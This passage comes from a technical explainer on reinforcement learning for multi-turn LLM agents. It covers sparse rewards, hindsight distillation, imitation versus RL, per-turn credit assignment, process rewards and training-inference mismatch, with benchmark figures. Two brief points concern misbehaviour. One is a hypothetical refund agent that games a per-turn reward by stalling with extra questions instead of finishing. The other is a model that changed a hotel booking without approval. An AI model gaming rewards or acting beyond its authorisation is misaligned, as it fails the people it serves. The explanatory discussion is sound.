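| WebArena | 9.8% | 22.0% | 26.0% |
| Web search | 18.8% | 34.0% | 38.3% |
| TextCraft | 42.0% | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| BabyAI | 66.7% | 92.2% | 96.7% |
| SciWorld | 1.5% | 50.5% | 57.0% |

ScalingInter-RL did better in all five, but only by 2 to 6.5 points, and most of the improvement came from ordinary RL. Judging by the scores, the WebArena test seems to have had 50 tasks, so the four-point gain there would be two tasks. A gradual schedule may also matter less elsewhere, since Wang and Ammanabrolu got their best result on the four-step quests by allowing 16 steps, the highest limit they tried, from the start.

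The SciWorld result suggests that RL can sometimes begin from rare successes. At a success rate of 1.5%, only about 11% of groups of eight would contain both a success and a failure if every task were equally hard, yet ordinary RL reached 50.5%. Most of the original model's few successes came from one type of question, about the lifespans of animals, and it may have learned something there that helped with the rest. Xi and colleagues also define the reward as a number between 0 and 1, so partial credit may have helped. But the 7-billion-parameter model scored zero on a handful of chemistry tasks both before and after training.

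Similarly, on TextWorld's eight-step quests, PPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 1% to 59%. RLOO, which like GRPO compares attempts with one another and has no critic, lowered it to 0%. Both runs started from the same low success rate, so how an algorithm uses its successes matters as well as how many it gets.

### Learning from failed episodes

A failed episode contains more information than its score. If the agent in the kettle example looks up the wrong order number, the database returns an error saying that no such order exists, which reveals the mistake long before the episode is graded. *What and When to Distill* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses such feedback in SERL, a form of selective hindsight distillation. Distillation means training one model to match another's probabilities. In SERL, the teacher is a recent copy of the model being trained, with hindsight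 as its only advantage.

The method works as follows:

1. The agent completes a group of episodes, and GRPO computes an advantage $A$ for each one as usual.
2. The teacher rereads each action with the environment's reply added to its context. It doesn't write a new action. It only assigns a probability to each token that the agent wrote.
3. For each token, the software computes the gap $\Delta$ between the log-probability from the teacher and the log-probability from the agent. A negative gap means that the token looks worse in hindsight.
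4. The gap becomes a weight, which the software keeps within narrow limits, and the weight adjusts the advantage:

$$w=\text{clip}\big(e^{\,\text{sgn}(A)\,\Delta},\,w_{\min},\,w_{\max}\big),\qquad \tilde A=A\,\big[(1-\alpha)+\alpha w\big]$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment and shrinks during training. The weights apply only to the action, such as a search or a click, and not to the model's reasoning.

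For example, a failed attempt might have an advantage of −0.58, with limits of 0.8 and 1.2 and $\alpha=0.5$. If the wrong lookup looks much worse in hindsight, its advantage becomes about −0.64. If the polite opening question looks better, its advantage becomes about −0.52. The update still penalizes both because the episode failed, but it penalizes the wrong lookup more.

This doesn't help when every attempt in a group fails, because the advantage is then zero and stays zero whatever weight it is multiplied by. SERL also has a small term that moves the agent's action probabilities towards the teacher's, and in such a group the model can learn only from this term. Relying on it more heavily would be risky, because the teacher has seen replies that the agent can't see when it acts. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a method that used hindsight distillation without the reward scored 33.3%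 on ALFWorld and 0% on the simulated store WebShop.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, SERL reached 90.0% on ALFWorld and 80.1% on WebShop, compared with 75.3% and 64.1% for GRPO. Hindsight probably accounts for only part of that gain, because the best competing method without distillation, which compares attempts in more detail than GRPO, reached 85.8% and 77.8%. Showing the teacher the rest of the episode instead of the immediate reply lowered SERL's ALFWorld score to 83.1%, perhaps because later events have many causes besides the action in question.

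### Whether imitation is enough

The best recent evidence that developers could skip RL and rely on imitation alone comes from *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Their system, TerminalHorizon, builds long terminal tasks and has another agent attempt each one to check that the task doesn't accidentally supply part of the solution. It then adds requirements that depend on the earlier work. The researchers collected 2,852 episodes, averaging 52.8 turns, from the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and trained Qwen3.5-27B to imitate them. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks, rose from 46.8% to 60.7%. It also improved outside the terminal, going from 5.5% to 17.2% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows.

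The demonstrations probably weren't all successes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed half of a sample of 100 tasks, but Zou and colleagues kept 93% of the episodes they collected. If the sample is typical, more than 40% of the training episodes failed their tests. The model may have learned as much from seeing how a capable agent investigates and checks its work as from seeing correct solutions. Longer demonstrations may not keep helping, since *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports that reliability stops improving beyond an intermediate length.

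Raoof and colleagues also got a large gain from imitation, raising Qwen3-32B's average on seven agent benchmarks from 22.8% to 44.8% by training it on 100,000 episodes. Two models that other teams had trained from the same base with RL averaged only about 27%, but those teams had each used about 4,500 training examples. Imitation is also limited by the supply of tasks. When Raoof and colleagues recorded more episodes of the same tasks, performance leveled off at around 30,000 episodes, and it rose further only after they added rewritten versions of some tasks. The choice of teacher mattered too. GPT-5.3-Codex did best on the benchmarks, but models that imitated it did worse than models that imitated any of the four weaker teachers.

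Neither project shows that RL is unnecessary for a large model. Zou and colleagues didn't run any RL, so we don't know whether it would have raised their 60.7% further. Raoof and colleagues ran it only on the 8-billion-parameter model, where the results favor combining it with demonstrations. About 10,000 demonstrations followed by RL on 5,000 tasks gave an average of 27.9% on the seven benchmarks, and 100,000 demonstrations without RL gave 27.4%, so RL replaced roughly 90,000 demonstrations.

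T1 is a more direct test on a larger model. Yang and colleagues started from a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters, which solved 43.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Imitation raised its score to 49.4%, and RL with partial credit raised it to 64.0%. The last figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because it comes from the best of several checkpoints that the team tested on the same 89 tasks. For much of the run the score was between 55% and 57%, which is still well above the result of imitation. An earlier run with pass-or-fail rewards reached only 47.2%, but it used different tasks and began from the original model, so partial credit may not be the reason for the difference.

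RL helped most on tasks where the model already succeeded fairly often. On tasks of medium difficulty, the success rate rose from 58% to 78%, while on hard ones it rose only from 30% to 33%. The success rate on easy tasks was already 100%.

However, T1's imitation stage was weak. When Zou and colleagues trained the same 122-billion-parameter model on their own demonstrations, it gained 15 points on the same benchmark, compared with 5.6 from imitation in T1. Each team ran its own tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that better demonstrations could have produced much of the gain that Yang and colleagues got from RL. The obvious next experiment is to run RL on the TerminalHorizon model.

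Imitation also requires a source of successful demonstrations. Zou and colleagues could imitate DeepSeek-V4-Pro because another company had already trained it. A laboratory with the strongest model available has to pay people for demonstrations or collect its own model's successful episodes, which are very rare on the hardest tasks.

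## Deciding which turn earned the reward

Once a model succeeds some of the time, the trainer has to determine which turns to encourage. GRPO gives all five turns of the kettle conversation the same advantage, even if one turn made it succeed and another nearly made it fail.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, show what that shared advantage contains. Let $R$ be the result of an episode, 1 or 0, and $\mu$ the average result over all attempts at the task. Let $V(S_k)$ be the chance of success given the history $S_k$ before turn $k$, and $Q(S_k,l_k)$ the chance once the model has also written its output $l_k$. Adding and subtracting $Q$ and $V$ gives

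$$R-\mu=\underbrace{R-Q(S_k,l_k)}_{\text{luck after the turn}}+\underbrace{Q(S_k,l_k)-V(S_k)}_{\text{the turn's own advantage}}+\underbrace{V(S_k)-\mu}_{\text{inherited state}}$$

"Luck" here means everything that happens later, including the model's own later choices. The trainer wants to know the middle term, but an outcome reward gives only the sum of the terms.

### How a good turn loses credit

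Suppose the model completes the refund in 70% of its attempts. In one attempt it has pulled up the wrong order, and from that point it would succeed only 20% of the time. On the next turn it notices that the order is for a toaster and searches again, which raises the chance to 60%. Later it sends the money to the wrong card and fails. For the turn that caught the mistake, the sum is

$$0-0.7=(0-0.6)+(0.6-0.2)+(0.2-0.7)$$

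The turn raised the chance of success by 40 percentage points, but the update treats it as a loss of 0.7. Averaging over many ways the conversation could continue still leaves the number negative, because the average result after this turn is 0.6, which is below 0.7.

Training can still move in the right direction. Suppose the model notices the toaster one time in five and otherwise carries on, which succeeds 10% of the time. Carrying on then scores −0.6 on average and noticing scores −0.1. The probabilities of the model's possible outputs must add up to one, so the stronger push against carrying on makes noticing more likely, even though its score is also negative. The two scores differ by 0.5, the same as the difference between the true advantages, which are +0.4 for noticing and −0.1 for carrying on.

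The inherited term therefore cancels out only if the model encounters the situation often enough to try both options. In a long conversation, the same situation may never recur. Li, Cao and colleagues correctly describe the inherited term as a bias in the estimate of a turn's advantage, but its effect on the average update is closer to noise.

### Why noise grows with the number of decisions

Let $g_k$ be the change to the parameters that would make the output at turn $k$ more likely. An episode of $K$ turns contributes

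$$(R-\mu)\,(g_1+g_2+\dots+g_K)$$

to the update. In any given situation, $g_k$ averages to zero over the outputs the model might have written, since making one output more likely makes the others less likely. The changes from different turns are therefore uncorrelated, and the expected squared length of their sum is the sum of their squared lengths. If the turns are similar, that is $K$ times the figure for one turn. The spread of a pass-or-fail score doesn't shrink as episodes get longer, so the variance of the update grows roughly in proportion to $K$. Keeping the noise constant takes about $K$ times as many episodes.

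Each token is also a decision, so the same reasoning applies, and a very long single answer is noisy too. In the earlier illustration, the model wrote ten times as many tokens in a 50-turn episode as in a single answer. By that count, the 50-turn episodes need ten times as many attempts for an equally reliable update, and each attempt takes 22 times as long.

Better credit assignment could remove this growth. The difference $R-\mu$ is the sum of each turn's advantage and the luck in each of the environment's replies. These terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of $R$, and the average turn's advantage accounts for at most $1/K$ of it. If the trainer could multiply each $g_k$ by that turn's advantage, the variance of the update would stop growing with $K$. With 50 turns, perfect credit assignment would help about as much as collecting 50 times as many episodes. The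 true advantages are unknown in practice, but this shows roughly how much there is to gain.

### How much one score can teach

A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which reaches 1 when $p$ is one half. At a success rate of 1.2%, as in the earlier 20-turn example, each episode provides only about 0.09 bits. A success would provide more than six bits, but it almost never happens, and a failure provides less than 0.02 because the trainer could have predicted it.

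In pretraining, a model receives the correct answer after every token, but in RL it may have to write thousands of tokens before it receives feedback on whether the attempt worked. In his 2025 essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that this reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. He expected the problem to get worse as developers moved to longer tasks.

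The illustration gives a figure in that range. If a model assigns the next token of a text a probability of one in eight, seeing that token provides three bits of information. If the model writes 10,000 tokens over a 50-turn episode, a pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit for the whole episode, or at least 30,000 times less per token. At a success rate of 1.2%, it provides about 320,000 times less per token on average.

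The best reply is that some bits are more useful than others. Much of what a model learns in pretraining, such as which synonym an author chose or when a minor battle took place, doesn't help it handle refunds. An outcome score is about the model's own behavior on the task. A model that can already search orders and issue refunds may only have to learn which of its existing habits to rely on, and that could take very few bits. In the ThinkingBox experiment, for example, 50 steps of RL were enough to stop a model from changing a hotel booking without approval.

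The reply is convincing for tasks the model can nearly do, but weaker when the model has to learn something new, because successes are then rare and each failure gives almost no information about what to do instead. Imitation has an advantage there, since a demonstration supplies the right token at every position. This fits the results for small models, where imitation before RL made a large difference.

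The number of bits per episode is also only an upper limit on what an algorithm can learn. Two algorithms can get the same score from the same episode and learn different amounts from it, and most research on credit assignment is aimed at getting closer to the limit.

### Predicting success from each turn

One approach is to train a critic that estimates the chance of success at every turn. One episode gives little evidence about any particular turn, but a critic learns from thousands of episodes and can apply what it learned to situations it hasn't seen before.

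ArCHer, the method of Zhou and colleagues, uses a critic for whole turns and an ordinary single-turn update for the tokens inside them. It keeps its past conversations in a store and repeats the following updates:

1. $Q(s,a)$, the value of reply $a$ after history $s$, moves towards the immediate reward plus the value of the next situation. The update minimizes $\big(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\bar V(s')\big)^2$.
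2. $V(s)$, the value of the history, moves towards the average value of the replies that the current model would write. The update minimizes $\big(V(s)-\bar Q(s,a)\big)^2$ for newly sampled replies.
3. The model writes a new reply to a stored history. The critic gives it the advantage $A=Q-V$, and the update increases $A(s,a)\sum_i\log\pi(a_i\mid s,a_{<i})$, where $a_i$ is the $i$-th token of the reply.

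The bars mark slowly changing copies of the critic, which keep the targets from moving too fast. In the third step, the critic scores the model's turns, so the model can train on old conversations without a customer or a website. Zhou and colleagues also prove that the worst-case error in the advantages is larger for a token-level critic than for one that scores whole turns, by a factor of $\gamma\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens per turn. With $\gamma=0.95$ and turns of 64 tokens, that factor is about 7.6.

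The ArCHer paper tested its method on a detective story, two versions of Twenty Questions, Guess My City and WebShop. ArCHer did better than every earlier method in the comparison on all of these tasks except the detective story, where it tied with the best. In WebShop, a GPT-2 model trained with ArCHer beat the much larger GPT-3.5, which was given carefully written prompts.

ArCHer's best-known result, a hundredfold gain in sample efficiency over PPO, comes from the full version of Twenty Questions. The policy, a GPT-2 model with about 100 million parameters, had to guess one of 157 words. It lost a point for each question until it guessed correctly, down to a minimum of −20. PPO took more than 100,000 samples to score just above −17, while ArCHer took fewer than 1,000. PPO was slow partly because, with noisy updates, it needed at least 1,024 new episodes per update to improve reliably.

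But −17 is a low target. Plain imitation scored −16.8 in a separate experiment that used only stored games. The hundredfold figure therefore reflects how slowly PPO starts to learn in one game with one tiny model, and is a poor guide to the gains elsewhere.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral 7B, on the easier version of Twenty Questions, with only ten possible words. It learned much faster than GPT-2. Mistral was the largest model their budget allowed, so they couldn't test what would happen with a model ten or a hundred times the size. In their experiments, ArCHer started more slowly than a rival that picked the best of five replies, because the critic's early estimates were poor. Training also became unstable when the store held only the 48 most recent episodes.

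Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, make a smaller change. They keep PPO but have its critic predict the future reward once per turn, just before the model replies. The advantage of turn $n$ is then

$$A_n=\delta_n+\gamma\lambda A_{n+1},\qquad \delta_n=r_n+\gamma V(s_{n+1})-V(s_n)$$

With no discount and $\lambda=0$, the turn that caught the toaster would get $0.6-0.2=+0.4$, whatever happened later. A higher $\lambda$ relies less on the critic and more on the actual result, so the critic's errors matter less, but luck in later turns affects the credit more.

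The discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks distant rewards much more when applied per token than per turn. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per turn, the first of 50 turns still gets about 60% of the final reward. The same value per token reduces a reward 10,000 tokens away to almost zero, so Li, Zhou and colleagues had to run token-level PPO without a discount.

The table gives average rewards for WebShop and for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which one bad move can make the level unsolvable. "Crash" means training failed. "Thinking" means the model wrote out long reasoning before each action.

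| Task | Model | GRPO | PPO, per token | PPO, per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, no thinking | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | Crash | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | Crash | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | Crash | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Using a critic made the biggest difference because it prevented the crashes. Applying it to turns instead of tokens helped little in WebShop and much more in Sokoban, though these are only two environments. The critic also made training harder to tune. Small changes to its learning rate or the policy's could ruin a run, and the critic's rate had to be five to ten times higher than the policy's.

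*CAPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a similar turn-level critic and measured where the gain came from. With a 4-billion-parameter model and no discount, the average WebShop score was 73.7 with token-level advantages and 74.8 with turn-level ones. A discount of 0.99 lowered the token-level score to 71.9 and raised the turn-level score to 78.1. So most of the benefit of turn-level advantages came from being able to use a discount, which reduces the noise from distant events.

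The full CAPO method, which also changes how PPO clips its updates, completed 58.2% of WebShop purchases, compared with 44.2% for GRPO and 46.0% for ordinary PPO. But on familiar tasks in ALFWorld, ordinary PPO did worse than GRPO, with 76.4% against 81.4%. A critic therefore doesn't always help, although PPO succeeded where a critic-free method failed in the TextWorld experiment described earlier. A critic also slows training. On WebShop, updating it took 101 of the 190 seconds in each iteration.

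With a critic, PPO can use every episode for a different task, whereas GRPO has to run each task several times. In one of Li, Zhou and colleagues' configurations, a batch of 32 episodes covered 32 tasks with PPO and only two with GRPO. The scores don't reflect this practical benefit, which would help most where a situation can't be repeated, as with a human customer.

### Comparing choices made in the same situation

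Methods without a critic can also give turns different credit if the model has tried several choices from the same point. The effect of earlier turns is then the same for all of those choices, so it cancels out when they are compared.

Sometimes such choices turn up by accident. When a model attempts one shopping task eight times, it will probably land on the same page of search results more than once. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these repeats in a method called GiGPO. After the episodes finish, the software collects all the steps that started from an identical state of the environment and compares their discounted returns. The total advantage is

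$$A=A^E+\omega A^S,\qquad A^S=\frac{R_t-\text{mean}(R)}{F}$$

where $A^E$ is the usual GRPO advantage for the whole episode, $R_t$ is the discounted return from this step, and the mean is over the steps in the same group. $F$ is either their standard deviation or 1, and $\omega$ is a weight, which Feng and colleagues set to 1.

Suppose in one attempt the model clicks the wrong item, goes back to the results, clicks the right item and buys it. In another attempt it moves on to the next page and never finds the item. With a discount of 0.95 per step, the right click has a return of 0.95, the wrong click 0.86 and the next-page click 0. Subtracting the mean gives +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60. The order is sensible, but the wrong click still gets a positive score because the model recovered from it, and it scores lower than the right click only because of the discount.

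Feng and colleagues compared GiGPO with GRPO on models from the Qwen2.5 family. The table shows success rates for the version with $F=1$.

| Task | Model size | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.5 billion | 72.8% | 86.1% |
| ALFWorld | 7 billion | 77.6% | 90.2% |
| WebShop | 1.5 billion | 56.8% | 67.4% |
| WebShop | 7 billion | 66.1% | 75.2% |

The extra calculation added only about half a second to a six-minute iteration. But Wang, Li and colleagues got less consistent results when they compared GiGPO with their own method. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, GiGPO scored 70.0% on familiar ALFWorld tasks, below GRPO's 73.6%. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it scored 88.6% against GRPO's 81.4%. In WebShop, it beat GRPO by almost six points at both sizes.

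GiGPO depends on situations repeating, and they repeat less outside small simulated worlds. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) found that even in ALFWorld, 30–36% of steps had nothing to compare with. For agents that search for information, exact matches are so rare that the software has to count similar results as matches. *KnowGPO* (2026) found that 79.4% of groups contained only one step under that looser rule. When nothing repeats, GiGPO becomes plain GRPO. A conversation about a broken kettle would come close to this, since customers rarely word a problem the same way.

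Many of the repeats also come from the model going in circles, so the largest groups become rarer as it improves. Two identical pages can also be different situations for the model, because it may have already looked at every item in one attempt and only just arrived in another. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) points out that comparing such steps can distort their advantages. Requiring the histories to match as well leaves fewer comparisons. In training runs that did so, *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that 33.7% of WebShop steps and 44.5% of ALFWorld steps got no signal from these comparisons.

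Li, Cao and colleagues create the repeats on purpose. Their method, Reverse-Turn Policy Optimization (RTPO), works backward through an episode:

1. The model completes one episode, called the trunk, and the software saves a snapshot of the environment before every turn.
2. Starting from the snapshot before the last turn, the model writes several alternative outputs. Each one's advantage is its result minus the average result of the alternatives.
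3. The trainer updates the model on the tokens of that turn only.
4. The software goes back one turn. The model again writes alternatives, and the newly updated model plays each of them out to the end.
5. This continues until the first turn.

The alternative turns share the same history, so earlier turns contribute nothing to the differences between their scores. Luck after the turn still affects the scores, but it averages out over enough alternatives. Training proceeds from the last turn to the first, so an early turn is scored with a model that has already practiced the later ones, and a good opening is less likely to fail because the model handles later turns badly. This order also avoids using episodes from an outdated version of the model.

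With Qwen3-8B on eight math and question-answering benchmarks, RTPO averaged 61.7, compared with 53.7 for GRPO and 57.7 for SeeUPO, another method that updates turns in reverse. Better credit assignment probably accounts for less than half of this gain. RTPO also ensures that the model sees the same text in training as it did when it acted, unlike the other methods in that test. When Li, Cao and colleagues gave every method the full history and compared only credit assignment on four math benchmarks, RTPO averaged 79.1, one point more than the best alternative.

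Another test compared RTPO with GRPO on airline customer service, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model. On 20 new tasks with four attempts at each, RTPO succeeded 14 times and GRPO nine times, but RTPO had used 41% more computing time. In a run with about the same computing time as GRPO, RTPO also succeeded nine times, but it solved seven tasks at least once, compared with five for GRPO.

The comparisons often gave no training signal. In the standard setting, the model wrote two alternatives at each point, and about 90% of the advantages were zero because both alternatives ended the same way. Adding a third alternative reduced this to 83%, but the model had to generate about two and a half times as many tokens in training.

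The number of turns that branching requires also rises steeply with episode length. Two alternatives at every turn of a five-turn episode take 35 turns, including the trunk, slightly fewer than the 40 in eight complete attempts. For a 50-turn episode, they take 2,600 turns, compared with 400 for eight complete attempts, and the 50 updates have to happen one after another. RTPO also needs an environment that software can restore to any point in an episode, which rules out live websites and human customers.

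### Rewarding single steps

All of these methods start from the final score. A process reward adds information by having something or someone judge the steps themselves.

The idea became popular through mathematics. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes an experiment by Lightman and colleagues in which people marked each reasoning step in a solution as right or wrong. A verifier model learned to predict these marks, and it improved results by about 8% over a verifier that had learned only from final answers. The verifier judged solutions that another model had already written, so the gain is evidence that step labels are informative, but only indirect evidence about RL.

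Having people label each step is expensive, so *AutoPSV* (2024) derives step labels from final answers. It trains a model to predict from a partial solution whether the answer will be correct, then labels as an error the first step where the predicted chance of success falls sharply. This calculation is nearly the same as a critic's advantage, so the boundary between process rewards and credit assignment is blurred. A process reward derived only from outcomes also can't contain more information than the outcomes did.

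A badly designed step reward can also teach the wrong behavior. Suppose a trainer rewards the refund agent at each turn according to its current chance of success. Once the agent has found the right order, it can collect more reward by asking another polite question than by finishing. Rewarding the *change* in that chance removes this incentive, because a question that doesn't affect the chance of success earns no reward. More generally, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an ideal process reward, while its $Q$ function can lead to a worse policy.

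Their main theorem concerns whether outcome rewards are inherently harder to learn from. The usual argument that they are goes as follows. A score for a whole episode only tells you about that particular sequence of steps, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. A score for a step applies to every episode that contains the step. Jia and colleagues show that this argument is wrong for a fixed collection of past episodes. A trainer can look for a function that gives each step a reward such that the rewards in every episode add up to its known total. For any policy $\pi$, the error in its estimated reward is then at most of the order of

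$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ is the number of episodes, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which $\pi$ takes some step in some state more often than the collected data do. Nothing in the formula grows exponentially with $H$ by itself, so Jia and colleagues conclude that any observed disadvantage of outcome rewards probably comes from the algorithms.

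There are at least two reasons to be careful about applying this conclusion to language agents. First, a language agent's state normally includes its whole history, so the last step already identifies the entire episode, and $C$ can grow exponentially with episode length. The theorem still holds, but a guarantee that outcome scores are about as good as step scores is of little use when the bound is enormous for both. Second, the result is only a bound, and even with fixed coverage, it requires eight times as many episodes when the length doubles.

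The theorem also assumes that the true reward builds up along the way, as points do in a game. In the refund task, the true reward is zero for each of the first four turns, so a record of the reward at every step would contain no more information than the final score. In such a task, trainers use "process reward" to mean an estimate of progress, and the theorem doesn't establish how much a good estimate would help.

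The result also changes when the model has to collect its own data, as it does in most multi-turn RL. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes under certain conditions. But it also presents a two-step problem in which the number of episodes needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with $d$, the number of dimensions in the reward function, while the number needed to learn from step rewards grows roughly as $d^2$. The problem is artificial, and real tasks may rarely look like it, but it disproves the claim that outcome rewards are always nearly as good as step rewards.

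### Why large runs often keep a single score

T1 and ThinkingBox, two of the bigger experiments described earlier, both used only a score for the finished episode.

A large developer has good reasons to give every turn in an episode the same advantage. The noise this adds shrinks as the batch grows, and extra episodes can run in parallel on more machines. The error from a bad critic or step grader doesn't shrink in the same way, and the model may learn to exploit it. A final test is also often easier to write than a step grader. The trainer of a refund agent can check the database without deciding in advance how many searches a good agent should make.

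A critic also takes up memory, and a developer training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters might have to store and update a critic of the same size. The evidence that this would be worth the memory comes from small models. None of the experiments with ArCHer, Turn-PPO, CAPO, GiGPO or RTPO used a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

Training on a single score per episode also works better than one might expect. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 4.1% of ALFWorld tasks before training and 72.8% after plain GRPO, in episodes of up to 50 steps. With GiGPO, the success rate was 13 points higher. This suggests that multi-turn RL did not have to wait for better algorithms, at least for tasks that a program can simulate and grade. Poor credit assignment makes each episode less useful, but a developer who can afford enough episodes can often train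 a model without solving that problem.

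## When the model being updated is not the model that acted

Collecting more episodes can make up for poor credit assignment only if the episodes still reflect how the model being trained would act. In a large run, the machines that produce episodes and those that update the model can assign different probabilities to the same text, which makes the data off-policy even if no one intended it.

### Where the mismatch comes from

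The simplest cause is that, in asynchronous training, the weights can change several times before an episode finishes. In the earlier illustration, a single answer took 20 seconds and a 50-turn episode took 445 seconds. If the trainer updates the model once a minute, the answer overlaps with at most one update and the episode with seven or eight. If the generating machines load new weights as soon as they arrive, different versions of the model write different turns of the same conversation.

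Software can cause a mismatch even when the weights are identical. Training systems generate text with programs built for speed, such as vLLM, and compute updates with other programs, such as FSDP. Both do the same math but add numbers in different orders, which can change the result because computers round as they go. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, adding 1 to 256 gives 256, because the format can't represent 257. So 256 + 1 + 1 gives 256 when added from left to right, but 258 when the two ones are added first. Real chips usually keep running totals at higher precision, which makes the errors much smaller, but a large model performs billions of additions for every token, so they can still add up.

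Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared vLLM and FSDP in experiments with a 32-billion-parameter model and found that the two programs gave significantly different probabilities for the same tokens. In extreme cases, one gave a token a probability of 1 and the other gave it 0. Part of the gap arose because the probabilities vLLM returned left out its final adjustments for sampling, so the team patched vLLM to include them.

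Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to rounding. For each token, every expert layer scores its experts and uses only the top few. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is used, and the rest of the calculation then runs through different parameters.

The two sides may also read different text. If an agent shortens its history as it works, a trainer that later joins all the turns into one sequence puts the missing text back. Li, Cao and colleagues point out that the importance ratio then becomes

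$$\rho^{\text{flat}}=\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid\text{full history})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid\text{shortened history})}$$

when both halves should use the shortened history. Suppose the refund agent is working from a summary of the kettle conversation and gives the refund call a probability of 0.9. With the whole conversation restored, the same weights give it 0.6. The ratio is 0.67, as if training had made the call much less likely, although nothing about the model has changed.

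A smaller version of this problem arises between turns. The software converts the model's tokens into text to check for tool calls, and many systems then convert the whole conversation back into tokens for the next turn. The new tokens are usually the same as the originals, but a word that the model wrote as two tokens may become one. The trainer then computes probabilities for tokens that the model never chose. *Agentic RL: Token-In, Token-Out Done Right* (2026), a practical guide, attributes to this the unexplained spikes in the loss when people add tools to a training loop that worked well for single answers. Saving the original tokens and passing them on unchanged fixes the problem.

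### How small errors multiply

The probability of an episode is a product with one factor for each token the model wrote, so the importance ratio for the episode is the product of the token ratios. If every token has a ratio of 1.001, the ratio over 10,000 tokens is

$$1.001^{10{,}000}\approx 22{,}000$$

This requires all the errors to be in the same direction. If each token were equally likely to be 0.1% too high or too low, the errors would mostly cancel and the total would typically be within about 10% of 1. Real errors can be larger than 0.1%. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) reports a discrepancy of around 2% per token when the generation software used 8-bit numbers. Over long answers, this compounded to a factor of about 7,000.

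The environment's replies don't affect the product, because their probabilities are the same under both versions of the model and cancel. Errors therefore compound just as much over a single 10,000-token answer as over a 50-turn episode in which the model writes 10,000 tokens.

The exact correction is to multiply each episode's contribution to the update by its full ratio. This is right on average, but a few episodes with huge ratios can drown out the rest. As an illustration, suppose the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.02. For an episode of $T$ tokens, the share of the batch that remains useful, known as the *effective sample size*, is then about

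$$\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]}=e^{-0.0004\,T}$$

For 1,000 tokens this is 67%, so a batch of 512 is worth about 343 episodes. For 10,000 tokens it is 1.8%, and the same batch is worth about nine episodes.

Correcting each token separately avoids the product but can still be noisy. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the disagreement between the two programs in a mixture-of-experts model. They estimated that exact token-by-token correction would raise their bound on the variance to more than 20 times its value without correction. A small number of extreme tokens caused this, and differences in which experts the two programs chose made such tokens more extreme.

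### Why clipping tokens is not enough

PPO and GRPO limit the ratios instead of applying them in full. For a token with ratio $\rho$ and advantage $A$, they maximize

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\text{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

With the common setting $\epsilon=0.2$, a token that training is making more likely stops receiving updates once its ratio passes 1.2, and one that training is making less likely stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. In the example above, every ratio is 1.001, so clipping changes nothing, even though the whole episode is now 22,000 times more likely. Each token's ratio corrects for the chance of choosing that token but not for the chance of reaching that point in the conversation, so token-by-token updates are biased, and the bias can grow with the episode's length.

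Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, examine how large the resulting error could be. The classical limit on it is

$$|\text{error}|\le T(T-1)\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the largest KL divergence between the two policies at any token. With 4,096 tokens and a $\delta$ of 0.0001, the limit is 1,677, for a reward that can't exceed 1. They derive tighter limits, but the best ones for the same example are between 4 and 8, which still guarantees nothing. These are worst cases, so they don't mean that training will fail. They do mean that the theory behind PPO can't reassure anyone who trains on long episodes.

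PPO's clipping is also lopsided. It doesn't limit the ratio when a token from a failed episode has a ratio far above 1. This makes sense if the model has become more likely to repeat a mistake, but a mismatch between programs can also raise the ratio. If the generation software gave the token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.9 because the two programs routed it to different experts, the ratio is 900 and the software error produces an enormous update. Some training libraries therefore add another cap for this case. The library that Li, Zhou and Lan used drops tokens from failed episodes when their ratio exceeds 3.

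### Other ways to weight an update

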